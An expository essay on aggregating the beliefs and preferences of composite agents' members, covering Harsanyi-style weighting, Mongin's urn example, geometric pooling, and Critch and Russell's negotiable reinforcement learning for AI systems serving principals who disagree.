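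Gilboa and colleagues welcomed this result partly because, if there were no way to combine everybody's preferences, a ruling party could feel excused from trying to represent the minority. However, their theorem allows one member to have all the weight, so it does not itself rule out a dictator. Further conditions would make every weight positive but would not determine how large each should be.

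### Unified agents that accept the takeover

For the takeover, the size of the weights makes all the difference. Let w be the weight that a unified agent puts on member 1's units, with 1 − w on member 2's, and let p be its probability for E. If E holds, its weighted gain is 60w − 80(1 − w), and if E does not hold, it is 60(1 − w) − 80w. Its expected gain works out as

280 × (p − ½) × (w − ½) − 10

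The last term is half of the 20 units that the takeover destroys. The rest is positive only if the agent cares more about the member that it expects to win. The table gives the expected gain for some combinations.

| Probability of E | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 11 | −10 | −31 | −52 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −52 | −31 | −10 | 11 | 32 |

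A unified agent refuses the acquisition if it cares equally about both members, regardless of its beliefs, or if it gives E a probability of 0.5, regardless of how it weights the members. But it accepts if it shares member 1's belief and its weight on member 1's units is above about 0.62.

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues does not require the weights for beliefs to match the weights for utilities. It is reasonable to let them differ, since one may trust a member's forecasts more without caring more about its goals. If they do match, the agent accepts the takeover only when one member has more than about 74 per cent of the weight.

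The agents that accept do so for reasons other than the members' agreement. An agent with p = 0.8 and w = 0.75 accepts because it thinks member 1 will win and cares more about member 1, while member 2's vote rests on the opposite forecast. The agent would go ahead even if member 2 adopted its view of E and tried to veto the plan.

When a gamble fails the shared-belief test, the minimax result behind the test guarantees only that some set of weights produces a unified agent that refuses the gamble under every belief. In the takeover, equal weights produce such an agent. The claim that "a unified agent" would refuse therefore depends on an assumption about the weights or about E.

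Equal weights depend on the scale used to compare the members' units, so they are not neutral. The figure of 0.62 rests on the assumption that a unit is worth the same to both members, which their choices cannot establish. Relative utilitarianism, a popular way of fixing the scale, counts each member's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. If each member could hold anything from 0 to 160 units, this gives equal weights, and the agent refuses the takeover. But suppose a different plan, which nobody is proposing, could leave member 2 with 1,000 units. Each of member 2's units then counts for less, member 1's weight rises to about 0.86, and the agent accepts the takeover if it gives E a probability above about 0.6.

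The members' risk attitudes also matter. If both are risk-seeking and their utility is the square of their units, the takeover raises the sum of their utilities from 20,000 to 26,000 in either state, so a unified agent that weights them equally accepts it whatever its beliefs. If both have logarithmic utility, the same agent refuses it whatever its beliefs.

### Two white balls

If the members' probabilities rest on different evidence, their average can be badly wrong. Mongin shows this with an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even (none or two) or odd (one).

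Before looking, everyone gives an even number a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. After drawing a ball, each person thinks the other ball is probably black, so someone who has drawn a black ball gives an even number a probability of 0.9, and someone who has drawn a white ball gives an odd number a probability of 0.9. If both people tell the observer that an odd number is 90 per cent likely, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

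Any weighted average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9, so linear pooling gives the wrong answer whatever the weights. Mongin concludes that even a unanimous judgement of which event is more probable need not bind an observer. This conclusion also defeated his own attempt to repair the Pareto principle by limiting it to people who rank both events and outcomes the same way. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, we can give the better one a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. The expected utility of a bet that pays the better outcome if some event occurs, and the worse one otherwise, is then the probability of that event. People who all think A more probable than B will therefore all prefer a bet on A to a bet on B, for the same reasons, and the repaired principle obliges the observer to agree with them.

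The urn example can be recast as an acquisition. An outside facility has two control units and works only if they are of different types. The rarer type makes up 10 per cent of all control units. A composite agent's two members each inspect one of the facility's units, and neither knows what the other member found. If the facility works, each member will have 160 units of capacity; if not, each will have 20. Both members happen to find the rarer type.

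Each member thinks the facility has a 90 per cent chance of working, so each expects 0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × 20 = 146 units and votes to acquire it. Unlike in the original takeover, they want the same result and give it the same probability. But both control units are of the rare type, so the facility cannot work and both members will fall to 20 units.

None of the safeguards so far prevents this. The members agree on the probability of success, so the acquisition is a lottery in the sense of Gilboa and colleagues. A unified agent that pools its members' beliefs linearly also gives success a probability of 0.9 and accepts, whatever its weights. The shared-belief test approves the acquisition too, because the belief the members already share justifies it for both of them.

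The votes contain the missing information. A member that had found the common type would have given the facility only a 10 per cent chance of working, expected 34 units and vetoed it. The facility works only if exactly one member finds the common type, and that member would veto it, so the composite agent acquires the facility only when it is certain to fail.

The unified agent that averages the two probabilities does no better. When the types differ, one member gives success a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the agent expects 90 units for each member and turns down a guaranteed gain.

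### Exchanging probabilities and exchanging evidence

Mongin notes that the problem depends on the two people not hearing each other's probabilities. In the facility example, if each member announces its probability of 0.9 before voting, each can work out that the other has also found the rare type. Both then give success a probability of zero, and announcing these new probabilities doesn't change them again.

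In more complicated cases, each round of exchange might lead to new probabilities. Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of rounds, someone could design a case where unanimity still misleads the observer, and that only an unlimited exchange would make unanimity reliable. He linked the conjecture to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same probability function, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

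To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that member 1 gives E a probability of 0.8 and member 2 gives it 0.2. Every private observation member 1 could have made, consistent with their common knowledge, would have led it to 0.8. The probability of E given the common knowledge alone is an average over these possibilities, so it is also 0.8. The same reasoning for member 2 gives 0.2. But the members started with the same probability function, so the two calculations must give the same answer, which contradicts the assumption.

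If the members backing the takeover still disagree after all their probabilities have become common knowledge, they must have started from different probabilities, or one of them has updated incorrectly. This helps the case for averaging their beliefs, because the average would no longer hide evidence that either had inferred from the other's probabilities. The remaining disagreement would be a difference in starting points that no observation has settled.

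The members can agree on a probability without having used all their evidence, though. Suppose the two types of control unit are equally common. Whichever type a member finds, it gives the facility a 0.5 probability of working. Both members announce 0.5, so neither learns anything from the other, and the condition of Aumann's theorem is already met. Each expects 90 units and votes against. If they had told each other which type they found, they would have known whether the facility would work, and half the time it would.

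### Averages and new evidence

Linear pooling also conflicts with Bayesian updating on evidence that everybody sees, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in the published version of their paper. Averaging the members' beliefs and then updating the average generally gives a different result from updating first and averaging afterwards.

Suppose the two members in the takeover example have equal weights and both learn something that is twice as likely if E holds as if it does not. Averaging their probabilities for E first gives 0.5, which the evidence raises to about 0.67. If they update first, member 1 goes from 0.8 to about 0.89 and member 2 from 0.2 to about 0.33, and the average is about 0.61.

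A unified agent that always holds the current average of its members' beliefs can lose money this way. Before anyone knows whether the evidence will appear, a bookmaker sells it a ticket for 0.65 that pays one unit if E holds, with a refund if the evidence does not appear. The agent accepts because it puts the probability of E given the evidence at 0.67. If the evidence does appear, the agent's belief in E is 0.61, so it sells the ticket back for 0.62 and loses 0.03 units whether or not E holds.

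Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, looked for rules that make a group rational, in that it maximises expected utility at any one time and changes its beliefs by Bayesian updating. He found that the only continuous rules that do so and meet a minimal Pareto requirement combine the members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. Geometric pooling raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales these products so that they sum to 1 across all states.

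With equal weights, the members' odds on E of 4:1 and 1:4 pool to 1:1. After the evidence, their odds are 8:1 and 1:2, which pool to 2:1. Updating the pooled odds directly gives the same result, so the bookmaker's trick no longer works.

Switching from linear to geometric pooling makes little difference to the takeover itself. If member 1's belief has three quarters of the weight, the probability of E rises from 0.65 to about 0.67. In most cases, the agent's weights on the members' units still determine the choice.

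Geometric pooling does better than linear pooling in the facility example if the agent applies it to a full list of states. Member 1 has ruled out every state in which the first control unit is common, and member 2 has done the same for the second. A state gets a pooled probability of zero if any member with positive weight gives it zero, so only the state with two rare units is left, and the agent correctly refuses. But if the agent applies the rule only to the two events "it works" and "it does not", the pooled probability of success is 0.9 again.

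The power to exclude states is dangerous when a member is certain for no good reason. If member 1 became certain of E, a unified agent that gave member 1's belief any weight would also have to be certain of E, however doubtful member 2 was. If member 2 were certain that E was false, there would be no pooled belief.

A geometric average also doesn't combine separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each member starts with a probability of 0.5 for E and privately observes something that is twice as likely if E is true as if it is false. Each member's probability rises to 2/3, and both linear and geometric pooling give 2/3. If the observations are independent, combining them gives odds of 4:1, or a probability of 0.8. Dietrich's rule is right for public evidence, but averaging 2/3 and 2/3 can't give 0.8.

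### Settling values and beliefs separately

Pivato and Tchouante conclude from examples like these that one theorem should not settle both a group's beliefs and its utility function. They regard the first as an epistemic problem and the second as an ethical one, and see no reason why the same conditions should determine both.

They argue further against restricted Pareto with an example of complementary ignorance, as in the game with the Joker. Two people and a planner begin with different probabilities for some event, 1/8, 1/10 and 1/6. Each then privately learns something different, and all three end up giving the event a probability of 1/4. Since they now agree, restricted Pareto applies, and it favours a gamble that pays off if the event does not occur. But the combined information of any two of them proves that the event will occur. Their agreement depends on who happened to learn what,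 so restricted Pareto may apply to a gamble one day when it did not the day before.

They add that a planner who knows enough about the members' probabilities to apply restricted Pareto can also see which states each member has ruled out.

An older approach, which Mongin calls the ex post school, keeps the two problems apart by applying the Pareto principle only after the uncertainty is resolved. Its members derive the group's utility function from people's preferences over outcomes that are certain, then combine it with whatever probabilities the observer thinks right. This avoids the urn problem, but Mongin finds the approach uninformative because it has no rule for choosing those probabilities. He also rejects the claim that it means the observer doesn't need to learn people's preferences between gambles. In the urn example, the observer learns the answer for certain from those preferences.

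Pivato and Tchouante's own proposal relies on events about which people with very different beliefs almost agree. Two people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature by ten degrees, but if their probabilities are reasonably smooth, both will give a chance close to 1/2 that its fifth decimal place is odd. They will agree even more closely about later decimal places. Private information hardly affects these probabilities, so agreement about them cannot be an accident of who learned what. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about gambles on such events, in the limit. Under some technical conditions, a group satisfies this very weak principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and the principle does not restrict the group's beliefs.

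For beliefs, they offer a separate principle about gambles that have only two possible results, which all the members rank in the same way. If every member prefers one such gamble to another, the group should too. When everyone maximises expected utility, this holds exactly when the group's probability function is a weighted average of the members'. But the principle also applies to the facility example. If the alternative were a facility that works only if the control units match, both members would prefer the original, and under the principle the unified agent would have to agree. So this half of the proposal seems to bring back the fault they found in restricted Pareto. Since the two halves are independent, one can accept only the half about values.

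In the takeover, this would leave the unified agent free to form its own view of E. With equal weights it doesn't need one, because it refuses however likely E is. If it puts a weight of 0.7 on member 1's units, it should accept if the probability of E is above about 0.68, so it makes sense to investigate the facility.

### Members with a range of probabilities

A unified agent has more freedom to choose when its members give only a range of probabilities for E. In *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) describe each member by a set of probability functions. A member unambiguously prefers one gamble to another if the first is better under every function in its set. Their version of the Pareto principle requires the group to follow a preference only when every member holds it unambiguously.

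Danan and colleagues give an example of why ordinary preferences are not enough. A country might install an expensive device that protects its fish stocks if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more but reduces catches if it warms by less. The technology industry wants to sell the device but expects only 2 degrees of warming, while the fishing industry expects at least 4, so they support it for conflicting reasons. Now suppose both industries come to believe that warming could be anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees, and both judge a plan by its worst case. The fishing industry still wants the device, because its worst case is the loss of all the fish. But if a treaty gave it access to a neighbour's cooler waters in a warm year, it would no longer want the device, even with the same beliefs and tastes. Danan and colleagues call this spurious hedging.

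Their principle leads to a weighted sum of utilities and restricts the group's set of probabilities to those that all members with positive weight consider possible. A group can therefore give weight to everyone as long as the members share at least one probability function. In the takeover, member 1 unambiguously wants to go ahead only if its whole range of probabilities for E is above 4/7, and member 2 only if its whole range is below 3/7. These ranges cannot overlap, so if both members are this sure of their votes, the unified agent must give one of them no weight.

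Danan and colleagues avoid this by weakening the principle further, so that it covers only gambles over outcomes on which all members have the same tastes. The group can then give weight to every member, even if their probability ranges do not overlap, and its own set of probability functions may contain any mixtures of the members' functions.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura (2025) propose that if no member considers one option at least as good as another, the group should not either. Suppose both members of the takeover share a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for E. Neither considers the status quo at least as good as the takeover, because each would gain from the takeover under some probability in that range, so the group should not consider it at least as good either. But a unified agent with equal weights ranks the status quo higher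 by 10 units under every probability. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when members' tastes are independent of each other, their principle forces the group to ignore all but one member, unless those with positive weight share one exact probability function.

Limiting the principle to common tastes works here too, and it complements the result of Danan and colleagues. Kurata and Nakamura's example is a reform that gives Ann and Bob 30 each in one state and takes 70 from each in the other, so it is worth having only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts that probability at 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob at 0.2 to 0.3, so neither endorses the reform. Danan and colleagues' rule would let the group adopt 0.8 as its only belief and endorse it. Under the new principle, the group's set must contain at least one mixture of every pair of probabilities drawn from Ann's range and Bob's. The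 pair 0.6 and 0.3 forces the group to include a probability between those two, which is below 0.7, so it cannot endorse the reform.

Ranges do not solve the problem of private evidence. Pivato and Tchouante object that rules like these still fix the group's beliefs by a single formula, regardless of what the members' beliefs are based on. In the facility example, each member's range is the single number 0.9, so every mixture of those ranges is 0.9 too.

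## AI agents built to serve principals who disagree about the facts

Each unified agent so far had a single probability for E, so one that cared equally about both members refused the takeover they both wanted. A machine can also act for several parties without settling on a single belief. Andrew Critch, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and then Critch and Stuart Russell, in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), worked out what such a machine would do. Critch and Russell, both AI researchers at Berkeley, call the parties principals, meaning the people, companies or states the machine acts for. They worried that two nations unable to agree on how a powerful shared system should behave would race to build their own.

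In their model, each principal has its own beliefs about which states the world can be in, how the machine's actions change them, and what the machine will observe. Each also has its own values for the possible courses of events. The principals need to share only the set of actions, the set of possible observations and the number of steps. Before the machine starts, they choose its policy, a rule for what to do after any sequence of actions and observations. The policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs.

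The model also assumes that the principals disagree even though their beliefs are common knowledge. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. It excludes cases like the facility with two rare control units, where the members would have changed their minds once they heard each other's probabilities.

### The cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour.

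A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out the bet. Suppose Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r. Giving Bob the whole cake is worth 30(1 − r) and halving it is worth 20, so if r is below 1/3 the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. If r is above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake, and in between it halves the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these options tie, but one principal can still expect at most 20. So for any weight, at least one principal expects less than the 27 they would expect from the bet.

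The cake bet fails the shared-belief test. Compared with half a cake, each person gains 10 by winning and loses 20 by losing, and 10 × 10 is much less than 20 × 20. Gilboa and his co-authors would therefore not count the betting policy as an improvement, even though Critch and Russell show that it is Pareto optimal.

### Whose beliefs, and whose priority

The general result starts from the observation that the machine can toss a coin between policies. Because of this, the pairs of expected utilities that the principals can reach form a convex set, one without dents in its edge. Any policy on the outer edge therefore maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂, where each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs. After the machine has made some observations o, a policy of this kind chooses the action a that maximises

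w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ | o, a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ | o, a)

Here P₁(o) is the probability principal 1 would have assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions. E₁(U₁ | o, a) is the utility principal 1 would expect if the machine now took action a. The machine therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. It also shifts priority, the product of w and P(o), towards whoever better predicted its observations. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the ratio of priorities never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

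In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights on Alice and Bob from 1:1 to 9:1, and the robot gives Alice all of it. The robot would follow the betting policy for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure of the colour they expected, a red cake would change the weights to 3:2 and the robot would split it equally, because neither would want to bet.

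The priorities change as probabilities do under Bayesian updating, and Critch uses this in the proof. He imagines a coin that lands on side 1 with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as principal 1 believes and principal 1's utility is the right one to maximise. Otherwise, both are true of principal 2. The machine behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is trying to find out how the coin landed. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to happen, which many people would regard as a confusion.

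The fictional coin lets the machine respect both principals' wishes without making either a dictator. With equal weights, a machine serving the two members of the takeover gives E a probability of 0.5, but counts member 1's units four times as heavily as member 2's if E holds. These are the same numbers as in the earlier redescription of the takeover, in which each member could make better use of capacity in the state where it won. The machine turns a disagreement about the facts into a difference in how much each member's units matter. A planner who must judge everyone's interests by one set of beliefs cannot do this. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* proves, for a broad class of imprecise beliefs, that such a planner must ignore somebody even if people's beliefs differ only slightly, so long as no probability function is among the most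 plausible for all of them.

### The takeover

Suppose both members have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, and the machine has to choose between the takeover and the status quo before anyone knows whether E holds. Using natural logarithms, each member expects a gain of

0.8 × log(160/100) + 0.2 × log(20/100) = 0.376 − 0.322 = 0.054

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.054, so the machine prefers the takeover to doing nothing. The gain is small, but any gain is enough, and the weights don't matter because any weighted average of two gains is a gain. By design, the machine never keeps the status quo when every principal prefers an available alternative, whatever their reasons, so it acts on spurious unanimity. A unified agent with one belief and equal weights on the same two logarithmic utilities refuses the takeover however likely it thinks E is.

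Once the machine has observed that E holds, the priorities are 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1 in favour of member 1. The change depends only on what the machine observes and how well each member predicted it, so it would have been the same if the facility had never been for sale. Before the observation, each member expects its own share to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. These expectations add up to 1.36, although the shares can only add up to 1.

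If the members are risk-neutral, a ratio of 4 to 1 means that the machine would rather get 10 more units for member 1 than 39 more for member 2. If they have logarithmic utility, the machine would aim to give member 1 four times as much as member 2. After the takeover member 1 has eight times as much, so the machine would give the next 20 units it acquired to member 2 and then divide new capacity 4 to 1.

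In one respect, this machine goes further than the composite agent with its vetoes. Suppose the machine learns that E holds before the takeover is decided. Member 2 now knows that it would lose 80 units, and would veto the takeover if it could. The machine gives member 1's gain a weight of 0.8 and member 2's loss a weight of 0.2, gets 0.054 again, and goes ahead. The members consented to the policy at the start, and the machine does not need their consent to each step.

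### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent to serve two principals with different beliefs. The agent moved around a grid in FrozenLake, a standard test environment that they had altered to contain two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it had not chosen. They computed the agent's policy with a standard planning algorithm, using 331 sample values for the balance of priorities between the principals.

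On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but at frame 9, after eight successful moves, it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 was certain that every move would succeed, while principal 2 gave each move a 0.8 chance of success. Each success therefore multiplied the odds in favour of principal 1 by 1/0.8, and eight successes multiplied them by about six. On the slippery lake, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its priority fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

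Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing principal would notice that it had lost, since a principal who expects nothing more from the machine may be tempted to stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations at each point on both routes of what would happen next if the loser's beliefs were true. On the slippery lake, principal 1's expected reward fell sharply after the first slip. On the reliable lake, principal 2's stayed high until frame 9, probably because principal 2 kept expecting a slip that would have given it all the priority, and then dropped sharply.

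The demonstration used one small grid and only two models of the ice, so we can infer little from it about how a larger system would behave. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper and its reviews, also objected to the word "learning" in the title, since the machine was given both models in advance and only had to plan. But the demonstration does illustrate that the losing principal may be content until its influence has almost gone.

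### Why the principals would sign

The strongest argument for such a machine is that each principal would choose it. Alice and Bob could instead have a robot that always halves the cake, but both would expect to do worse with it. A designer who makes the machine ignore their beliefs has to replace them with some other belief, and neither Alice nor Bob will think it as good as their own.

Critch's interest in this is practical. In an interview with Filan (2020), he explained that people will cooperate only if the joint plan is better for each of them than their best alternative. If the plan could be improved for one party without hurting the other, it may needlessly fall short of someone's best alternative, and negotiations may fail. That failure could matter a great deal when the alternative is an arms race, in which each side has less time to make its own system safe. Critch and Russell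 also consider smaller cases, such as a family sharing a team of domestic robots or several companies sharing a security system.

This is an argument for cooperating, so its strength depends on what happens if people don't. It is strong if the alternative is a race between armed states. In the takeover, each member would otherwise keep its 100 units, so the argument provides very little reason to proceed beyond the members' own enthusiasm.

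The result also leaves open how much weight each principal should start with. Critch points out that a machine that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, and that meeting the condition does not guarantee that both do better than their best alternatives. So both principals would agree to only some of these machines, and they still have to bargain over which one to build.

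### Who pays for a mistake

Critch doesn't claim that machines ought to work this way. He told Filan that the theorem is "simultaneously a negative result", and used their interview as an example. Suppose Critch cares about privacy and agrees to use some recording software because he wrongly believes it is safe, while the interviewer knows it is not. Both like the plan, but Critch is harmed by it. Such a machine makes a similar small bet at every step, and the principal with the worse predictions keeps losing priority.

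Even a modest disagreement about the facts can leave one member's wishes counting for almost nothing. Suppose the machine repeatedly observes an event that occurs 60 per cent of the time, and member 1 always gives it a probability of 0.6 while member 2 always gives it 0.5. If the event occurs in 60 of the first 100 observations, member 1's priority relative to member 2's grows by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. After 500 observations at the same rate, the factor is about 24,000.

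Member 2 does badly partly because its model does not allow it to learn. If it had started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, it would have learned the rate from the same observations and been behind by a factor of only about 18 after 500 of them. The machine therefore penalizes false confidence much more than ignorance, as principal 1 found on the slippery lake. But this does not help anyone whose model is wrong in a way they never thought of.

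Filan suggested that some institutions, such as the stock market, already reward people who know more and seem stable. Critch objected that the stock market gives a lot of resources to the people and institutions that are good at predicting it, and leaves others out. Filan answered that someone who knows little about companies can still buy an index fund. A principal could similarly adopt the other's beliefs, and the priorities would then never move. The principal would keep its influence, but the machine would judge its interests by beliefs that the principal considers wrong.

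The loser's wish to withdraw is also a problem for the argument in favour. Critch and Russell say that bets of this kind could make negotiations more successful, provided that the principals still uphold the contract after the machine has settled the bets. If Bob can switch off the robot when he sees a red cake and insist on half, then the policy worth 27 to Alice was never really available. The machine is more attractive than a fixed split only if the principals can bind themselves. Two rival nations sharing a powerful system would probably find this hardest, though they are the principals Critch most hoped to help. Once E had occurred, Member 2 could even make the reasonable-sounding proposal to build a new machine with equal weights.

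A NeurIPS reviewer also thought that people often prefer a fair agreement to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them. Critch seems to agree, since he told Filan that fairness should be a further constraint and that he didn't know how to balance it against cooperation. The same reviewer thought it impractical to assume that the machine knows the principals' beliefs, which they may be unwilling or unable to state precisely.

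A principal can gain by misreporting its beliefs, although another reviewer suggested that it does best by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the machine will divide 100 units between two principals with logarithmic utility after observing whether E holds, and they have no other units. With equal weights and honest reports of 0.8 and 0.2 for the probability of E, principal 1 gets 80 units if E holds and 20 if it does not. If it reports 0.6 instead, it gets 75 or 33. Given its real belief, the honest report is worth about 61 guaranteed units and the false one about 64, so it gains by understating how much it disagrees. Critch lists this kind of incentive among the problems he had not solved.

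*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and *Servant of Many Masters* treat two principals for simplicity, and their results extend to any number. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, notes that a popular AI agent may have millions of principals, and that obtaining informed and specific consent from all of them would be highly impractical if not impossible. If the principals have not examined the policy, the claim that each would sign it rests only on the designer's guess about their beliefs. A principal could then lose most of their influence in a bet they never knew they had made.

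### Whether they have finished talking

All of this assumes that the principals still disagree after hearing each other out. Critch doubts that this often happens. In his experience, people who seem to disagree persistently can always find some confusion or difference in information if they talk longer. He also thinks a builder should treat beliefs differently from preferences, because one can try to leave people's preferences alone but can help them improve their beliefs by sharing what they know. He acknowledged that his work on the machine left this out. His 2017 paper suggests that a principal might give up some of its weight in exchange for another's information, but does not say how.

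*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much communication agreement takes. It cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents with a common prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, to agree to within ε with probability 1 − δ, however many states there are. Agreeing to within 0.1 with 90 per cent probability would take something like 1,000 messages. The paper then drops the common prior, which it describes as unlikely even between two humans. If the members backing the takeover do have a common prior, a machine that starts betting early will settle bets that a longer conversation would have made unnecessary.

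### Later work

Critch said in 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest but that there had been little follow-up work. Russell had by then summarised the theorem in one line of a slide deck hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), writing that the weights follow "whose predictions turn out to be correct". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the idea that AI systems should maximise an aggregate of human preferences, cites Critch and Russell for the caveat that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs.

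The online essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies the theorem to agents that agree on a joint policy themselves instead of building a machine to serve them, which makes them more like the composite agent in the takeover. The agents' weights change like the fortunes of gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, staking the share of their money that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. The essay argues that a selfish member would not want to bet its influence this way, because it would take into account that a small loss of weight often has no effect on what the group does but changes everything at certain tipping points. So a member may like the policy as a whole but not the individual bets. According to the essay, members make these bets for the sake of the group, because the bets keep the joint policy Pareto optimal.

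*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) judges the members' gains differently and gets a much less favourable result. It treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. When two agents combine, their joint distribution lies between their own, and the paper calculates each agent's expected welfare under the joint distribution instead of under the agent's own. With only two outcomes, at most one agent can be better off, because each gains only if the combination makes its favoured outcome more likely than it had thought. If one agent gives E a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, every combination makes both worse off. Both members of the takeover are optimistic because each calculates with its own probabilities, as Critch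 and Russell's machine allows.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies several AI agents that have different subjective beliefs and interact strategically, rather than one machine with several principals. A central mechanism collects the agents' confidential reports and sends each agent private recommendations, which it can coordinate across agents. Such research may help with the incentive to misreport, because it treats an agent's report as a strategic choice. In Critch and Russell's model, everyone already knows the principals' beliefs, so the principals have nothing to report.

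## When subagents inside one AI system would take the gamble

Critch and Russell's machine goes ahead with the takeover because its builders designed it to respect every agreement between its principals. Perhaps no one chose such a rule for an AI system that was assembled from several models, or that is merely described as a set of subagents. The subagents can still take the gamble, but only under certain conditions.

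The unified agent in this comparison has logarithmic utility over the total capacity. Its belief is an average of the members' beliefs, in which each member counts in proportion to the capacity it controls. It gives E a probability of 0.5, but its belief hardly matters, because the total falls from 200 units to 180 in either state and it refuses. Two members with logarithmic utility accept if all of the following are true:

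- They still give E very different probabilities after sharing their evidence.
- The composite agent goes ahead whenever every member prefers the plan.
- The division of the gains depends on E.
- The members cannot bet with one another on E.

### Beliefs, votes and shares

The members have to disagree widely about E. Members with logarithmic utility need a 77 per cent chance of winning, so if one gave E a probability of 0.75 and the other gave it 0.25, both would veto the gamble. They also have to keep disagreeing after they talk, which rules out members that started from the same probabilities and have fully discussed their estimates.

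The takeover passes even under unanimous consent, the most cautious voting rule. A majority rule would approve every plan that unanimity approves, and others too. A rule that combines the members' forecasts before anyone compares the plans stops the takeover, and a system with such a rule is already close to being a unified agent.

Disagreement about E can produce a bad agreement only if the members also stand to win in different states. Suppose a contract gave each member half of whatever the composite agent ended up with. The takeover would then leave each member with 90 units instead of 100, whether or not E held, and both would veto it. Under the same contract, suppose another acquisition would bring the total to 300 if E holds and 120 if it does not. Member 1 expects E, so it would like to swap its 100 units for 150 or 60, but member 2 would veto the deal. With fixed shares, a logarithmic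 member's vote depends only on whether it expects the logarithm of the total to rise. If every member expects that under its own belief, then so does anyone who holds an average of their beliefs, and the unified agent accepts too.

### Betting inside the agent

The takeover is an expensive way for the members to bet on E, and they could bet directly instead. Suppose they trade tickets that pay one unit if E holds. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens in a market of this kind when everybody has logarithmic utility and takes the price as given. The price at which purchases and sales balance is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. A trader with wealth w and probability p ends up with

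w × p / P if the event occurs, and w × (1 − p) / (1 − P) if it does not,

where P is the price.

In the takeover the price is 0.5. Member 1 buys 120 tickets for 60 units, so it will have 100 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 160 units if E holds and 100 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 40 if it does not. Member 2 sells those tickets, so it will have 40 units if E holds and 160 if it does not. Their combined holdings are 200 units in both cases.

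The winner gets the same from the bet as from the takeover, but the loser keeps 40 units instead of 20. Given its own belief, each member values the bet at about 121 sure units and the takeover at about 106. A composite agent whose members can bet will therefore not want the takeover.

The bet also changes how the members judge the next offer. Member 1 now has 160 units if E holds and 40 if it does not, so an extra unit brings the same expected benefit in either state (0.8/160 = 0.2/40). The same is true for member 2 (0.2/40 = 0.8/160). Both members will now trade units in one state for units in the other one for one, as if both gave E a probability of 0.5. They still disagree about E, but they agree on what a claim on E is worth. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) shows more generally that in a market where people can trade claims on everything, they must agree on the price of every claim, whatever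 they believe.

### No acquisition that the unified agent would refuse

Once the members have made their bets, they will therefore never unanimously accept an acquisition that the unified agent would refuse. This holds for any number of members and states, and for any way of dividing the proceeds.

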